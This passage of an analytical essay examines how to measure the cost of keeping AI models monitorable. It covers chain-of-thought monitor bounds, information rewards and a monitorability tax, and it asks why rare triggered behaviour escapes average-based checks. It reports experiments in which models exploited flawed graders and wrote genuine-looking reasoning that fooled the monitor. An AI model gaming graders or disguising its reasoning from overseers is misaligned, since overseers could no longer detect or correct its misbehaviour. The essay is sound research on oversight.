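A real monitor may still do poorly when the minimum is met, because mutual information counts the full content of an encrypted message even if the monitor can't decrypt it. Usable information depends on what the monitor can extract.

Developers also can't easily estimate I(Y;Z|X) for a kind of misbehaviour they haven't labelled. They can more easily estimate I(O;Z|X), the information that the reasoning gives about the whole output. Anwar and colleagues show that

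I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X),

where I(O;Z|Y,X) is information about other aspects of the output. For example, the reasoning might state which variable names a program will use, but not whether the program works beyond its tests. It would be informative about the output and useless for detecting cheating. So even if a model can't solve a task without its written reasoning, that reasoning need not reveal what the overseer wants to know.

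Anwar and colleagues divide a real monitor's shortfall into two errors. The information gap measures how far the monitor's prediction of the output, given the reasoning, is from the model's true behaviour. Elicitation error measures how badly the monitor would judge the property even if it could see the output. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, and if they add up to ε nats, the monitor's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the ideal. This guarantee is loose, because a total of 0.08 nats still allows a shortfall of 40 percentage points.

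Separating the two errors is useful because they have different remedies. The information gap shrinks when the monitor better predicts the particular model it is monitoring, and using the model itself to predict its outputs removes the gap. Reducing elicitation error requires a more capable monitor, more computation or a better way of asking for the judgement. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models.

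#### Rewarding informative reasoning

They then tried to make reasoning more informative through training. Models with 7 billion parameters learned to write code, solve hard maths problems and translate mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean. The automatic grader for each task had a flaw that let a model score well without doing it properly. A monitor read the reasoning and judged whether the model was exploiting the flaw.

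Their proposed reward estimates I(O;Z|X) from 16 attempts at the same prompt. It is high when the reasoning that preceded an output predicts that output better than the reasoning across all 16 attempts does. It requires no labelled examples of misbehaviour.

The table shows results near the end of training. "Monitor's approval" is an extra reward for reasoning that the monitor judges honest, and the "sound grader" has no flaw.

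| Task | Training reward | Monitor accuracy | Tasks properly done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Flawed grader and monitor's approval | 28.5% | 25.4% |
| Code | The same, plus information reward | 88.9% | 71.2% |
| Code | Sound grader only | 92.1% | 78.3% |
| Maths | Flawed grader and monitor's approval | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| Maths | The same, plus information reward | 94.3% | 19.0% |
| Maths | Sound grader only | 90.2% | 23.6% |
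| Lean | Flawed grader and monitor's approval | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Lean | The same, plus information reward | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Lean | Sound grader only | 78.7% | 34.1% |

Rewarding the models for winning the monitor's approval made the monitor nearly useless on two of the tasks. The models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while their outputs still exploited the flaw.

Adding the information reward kept the reasoning informative enough for accurate monitoring on code and maths, but only partly on Lean. Models trained with it completed a smaller share of tasks properly than models trained with a sound grader, by 5 to 11 percentage points. This gap can't all be attributed to keeping the reasoning readable, because on code and Lean the sound-grader models completed more tasks properly and were also easier to monitor, so there was no trade-off. Some of the gap probably comes from the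 flawed grader, which the models trained with the information reward still exploited on 12% of coding attempts and 26% of Lean attempts. Maths is the only area where these models were easier to monitor than the sound-grader models but performed worse.

A cleaner test is to add the information reward to a sound grader. Anwar and colleagues found that this could reduce both performance and monitor accuracy, although careful tuning mostly prevented it. In a test on a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, the effect on task accuracy depended on the prompt. With the standard prompt, the model answered 81.6% of difficult science questions correctly with the information reward and 91.4% without it. When the prompt explained how the reward worked, the figures were 90.0% and 89.8%. The reward hardly changed scores for how clear and complete the reasoning was with either prompt, so the loss of accuracy with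 the standard prompt brought no measured gain in readability.

#### Problems with the measurements

A monitor can be accurate even when the reasoning it reads is uninformative. When the coding model trained on the flawed grader alone, the monitor was right 92.5% of the time, although the estimated information in the reasoning was close to zero. The model exploited the flaw in 96% of its attempts, so a monitor that always answered "cheating" would have been right more often.

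Reasoning can also score well for readability and still misrepresent what the model did, just as a decoder that ignores its input can produce a realistic photograph. A language model rated the reasoning for clarity and completeness, each out of 4. The maths model whose monitor was right only 6% of the time scored 3.95 for clarity and 3.27 for completeness.

The information estimates also can't be compared with the theoretical minimums, although both are in nats. The estimates concern the whole output instead of the property Y, and Anwar and colleagues divide them by the output's length. Several are negative, although true mutual information cannot be. The estimates also use the model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model could decode would still score well. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities to avoid this, but did not test this.

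### A cost in inference compute

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures a cost that developers pay each time they run a model. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, and tests it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations change the model's situation and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Others test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took to reach a solution, or predict a property of its output, such as cheating.

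Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and reading their reasoning worked much better than reading only their actions and answers. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, and ran each with different amounts of reasoning. A small model that reasoned at length could be about as capable as a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Running the small model this way takes more inference compute, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

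The same report also uses "monitorability tax" for the slight loss of capability compared with using that extra compute on the large model. The term could therefore mean either the extra compute needed to keep capability fixed or the capability lost when compute is fixed, and anyone reporting a single figure would have to specify which.

This trade-off is more useful to an overseer than a count of edges or latents because it relates a monitor's performance to a resource that developers already budget for. The performance score, g-mean², is also harder to inflate than plain accuracy. It is usually defined as the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate, so a monitor that always gives the same answer scores zero.

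The evidence is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. OpenAI measured capability only on maths, science and coding, and ignored the extra time a user would wait. Monitors also did badly on one set of tests of whether a model was trying to please the user.

OpenAI found that monitoring was more effective when it asked a model follow-up questions about what it had just done and read its reasoning about them. A developer could do this extra work only for suspicious cases, not for every answer. OpenAI has since released datasets and code from this work, and has added results on the full set of evaluations to its published reports on several models, including GPT-5.4 thinking. If other developers do the same, readers will be able to compare models on the same tests.

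### Behaviour too rare to affect an average

Suppose a model is harmless except on one input in a million, where it deletes the user's backups. Leaving this behaviour out of an explanation adds only 0.0001% to the explanation's average disagreement with the model. If the overseer accepts any explanation with an average disagreement of up to 0.1%, an accepted explanation could omit a thousand behaviours this rare.

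The shortest acceptable explanation is likely to omit rare exceptions, because it allows errors where they save the most bits per unit of disagreement, measured as the fraction of inputs the explanation gets wrong. Identifying one exception among a million equally likely inputs takes about 20 bits, so omitting it saves about 20 million bits per unit. Omitting a rule that takes 100 bits to state and affects one input in 2,000 saves only 200,000 bits per unit, so the rare exception is omitted first.

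This doesn't happen if the rare behaviour follows from a general rule. An explanation that includes "the model obeys instructions in any document it reads" predicts that the model will delete backups when a document tells it to. The danger is greatest for behaviour that has its own trigger.

Measures of monitoring have the same weakness when they average over ordinary inputs. If a model behaves harmfully on one input in a million, a monitor that always answers "harmless" is right 99.9999% of the time, and a perfect monitor can improve accuracy by only one millionth. Fully disclosing the behaviour would add at most about 0.00002 bits to the average information in the model's reasoning.

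An explanation that is allowed to be wrong on one in a million requests could omit that a model deletes backups that often. If the model handled 100 million requests a day, it would delete backups about 100 times a day. Random testing would need about 3 million inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing this happen even once. An overseer could tighten the tolerance to below one in a million, but the explanation would then have to describe everything else the model does at least that often, including harmless quirks.

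### Worst-case and weighted distortion

One reply is to limit the largest error on any input instead of the average. If every disagreement counts as 1, any limit below 1 again requires the explanation to match the model on every input. A graded measure is more practical. An unpredicted change of wording might count as 0.01 and an unpredicted deletion as 1, with a limit of 0.1. The explanation could then ignore changes of wording, however common, but would have to predict every deletion.

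Checking that an explanation meets the limit is difficult. Testing a sample of inputs can't establish the worst case, and proofs have given useful guarantees only for small networks or narrow parts of larger ones. Searching for bad cases is easier, but the results depend on how thorough the search is, as Bushnaq and colleagues found with their weight decomposition.

Another option is to weight each error by its importance before averaging. The deletion would need a weight of more than 1,000 to exceed a tolerance of 0.1% by itself. Assigning that weight to particular inputs requires knowing which inputs are dangerous, which may be what the overseer is trying to find out. Weighting consequences, such as any irreversible action, is easier because the overseer doesn't need to know what triggers them. But the weight can't affect a measured average until someone finds an input that causes the action.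 Weighting therefore helps more with defining a good explanation than with testing one.

#### Limiting what the omitted detail can do

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose handling the worst case by limiting how much influence the details left out of an explanation could have, rather than by checking the explanation input by input.

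The idea comes from renormalisation, a method in physics for describing a system at different levels of detail. A physicist averages over the finest details, adjusts the remaining quantities so that they still give the right large-scale predictions, and repeats. With each step, some quantities matter more and others matter less. Physicists can ignore the ones that matter less if they have little effect at the larger scale.

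Greenspan and colleagues hope to do the same with networks. For example, a small SAE may have one latent for scientists, while a larger one has separate latents for Einstein and Turing. A guarantee would establish when an overseer can use the general latent without missing anything important about the specific ones. Greenspan and colleagues call this condition separation of scales.

This is a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues have not yet proved such a guarantee for a language model. They also acknowledge that it is unclear which scale to use in a network, since networks have no obvious equivalent of physical distance. Rare behaviour would be a hard test. They mention low-variance directions in activations as a possible sign of detail that is unimportant to the network. But a direction that is active on only one input in a million has low variance because it is rarely active,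 even if its effect is large when it is. A good method would have to detect that effect and classify the detail as important.

### What a stated cost has to specify

"Readability costs 10%" could mean many different things. A figure that an overseer could use has to specify at least five:

- **The model family.** The cost is the difference between a readable model and the best alternative, so it depends on which models are allowed. A poorly trained alternative makes readability look cheap.
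- **The input distribution.** A model may be easy to explain on simple Python tasks and hard to explain on everything its users ask.
- **The distortion.** The figure should state how far the explanation may depart from the model, and whether the limit is an average, a weighted average or a worst case.
- **The overseer.** A person with ten minutes, a linear classifier and a large language model can extract different amounts from the same description.
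- **The unit.** Bits, loss, compute and percentage points can't be added together without a conversion between them.

Rao advises regulators to specify the permitted error, the inputs and the purpose, which covers part of this list. The table applies the list to several existing measurements.

| Measurement | Model family | Inputs | Distortion | Overseer | Unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
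| Sparse weights (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues) | Small transformers trained on Python | 20 simple tasks | Average loss of a pruned circuit | None; counts edges instead | Compute |
| Correct dictionaries (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | SAEs with 50 latents | Artificial data | Average squared error | None; the true concepts are known | Squared error |
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | Transformers that find the largest of four numbers | All 17 million | Guaranteed accuracy lost | A program that checks the proof | Arithmetic operations |
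| Information reward (Anwar and colleagues) | Mainly 7-billion-parameter models | Code, maths and Lean tasks | Monitor's average error | A 7-billion-parameter model | Percentage points of task performance |
| Monitorability (OpenAI) | A series spanning 100-fold pretraining compute | 24 environments | Monitor's errors with and without the property | Language models | Inference compute or capability |

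All five specify a model family and a set of inputs, but the inputs are mostly narrow or artificial. Only the compact proofs cover every possible input, and they apply to networks that perform very simple tasks. Sparse weights give smaller circuits for 100 to 1,000 times the compute, but that figure doesn't show whether the smaller circuits improve oversight. SAE scores can't fill that gap yet, because the common ones did poorly when researchers audited them.

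Costs in one unit can sometimes be converted to another. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, expressed the extra loss of their decomposition as a share of the original model's training. One could similarly convert the percentage points lost to an information reward into the extra compute needed to regain them, but nobody seems to have measured this.

To use invented numbers, a complete estimate might be that, for a given series of models and mix of requests, raising a specific monitor's detection rate for cheating from 80% to 95%, with false alarms held at 1%, takes 1.5 times the inference compute at equal capability. OpenAI's measurements come closest to this, but they use test environments instead of ordinary requests and don't establish how well monitors would catch behaviour as rare as one input in a million. The overseer is also always a language model, so the measurements don't show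 how much a person with limited time would understand.
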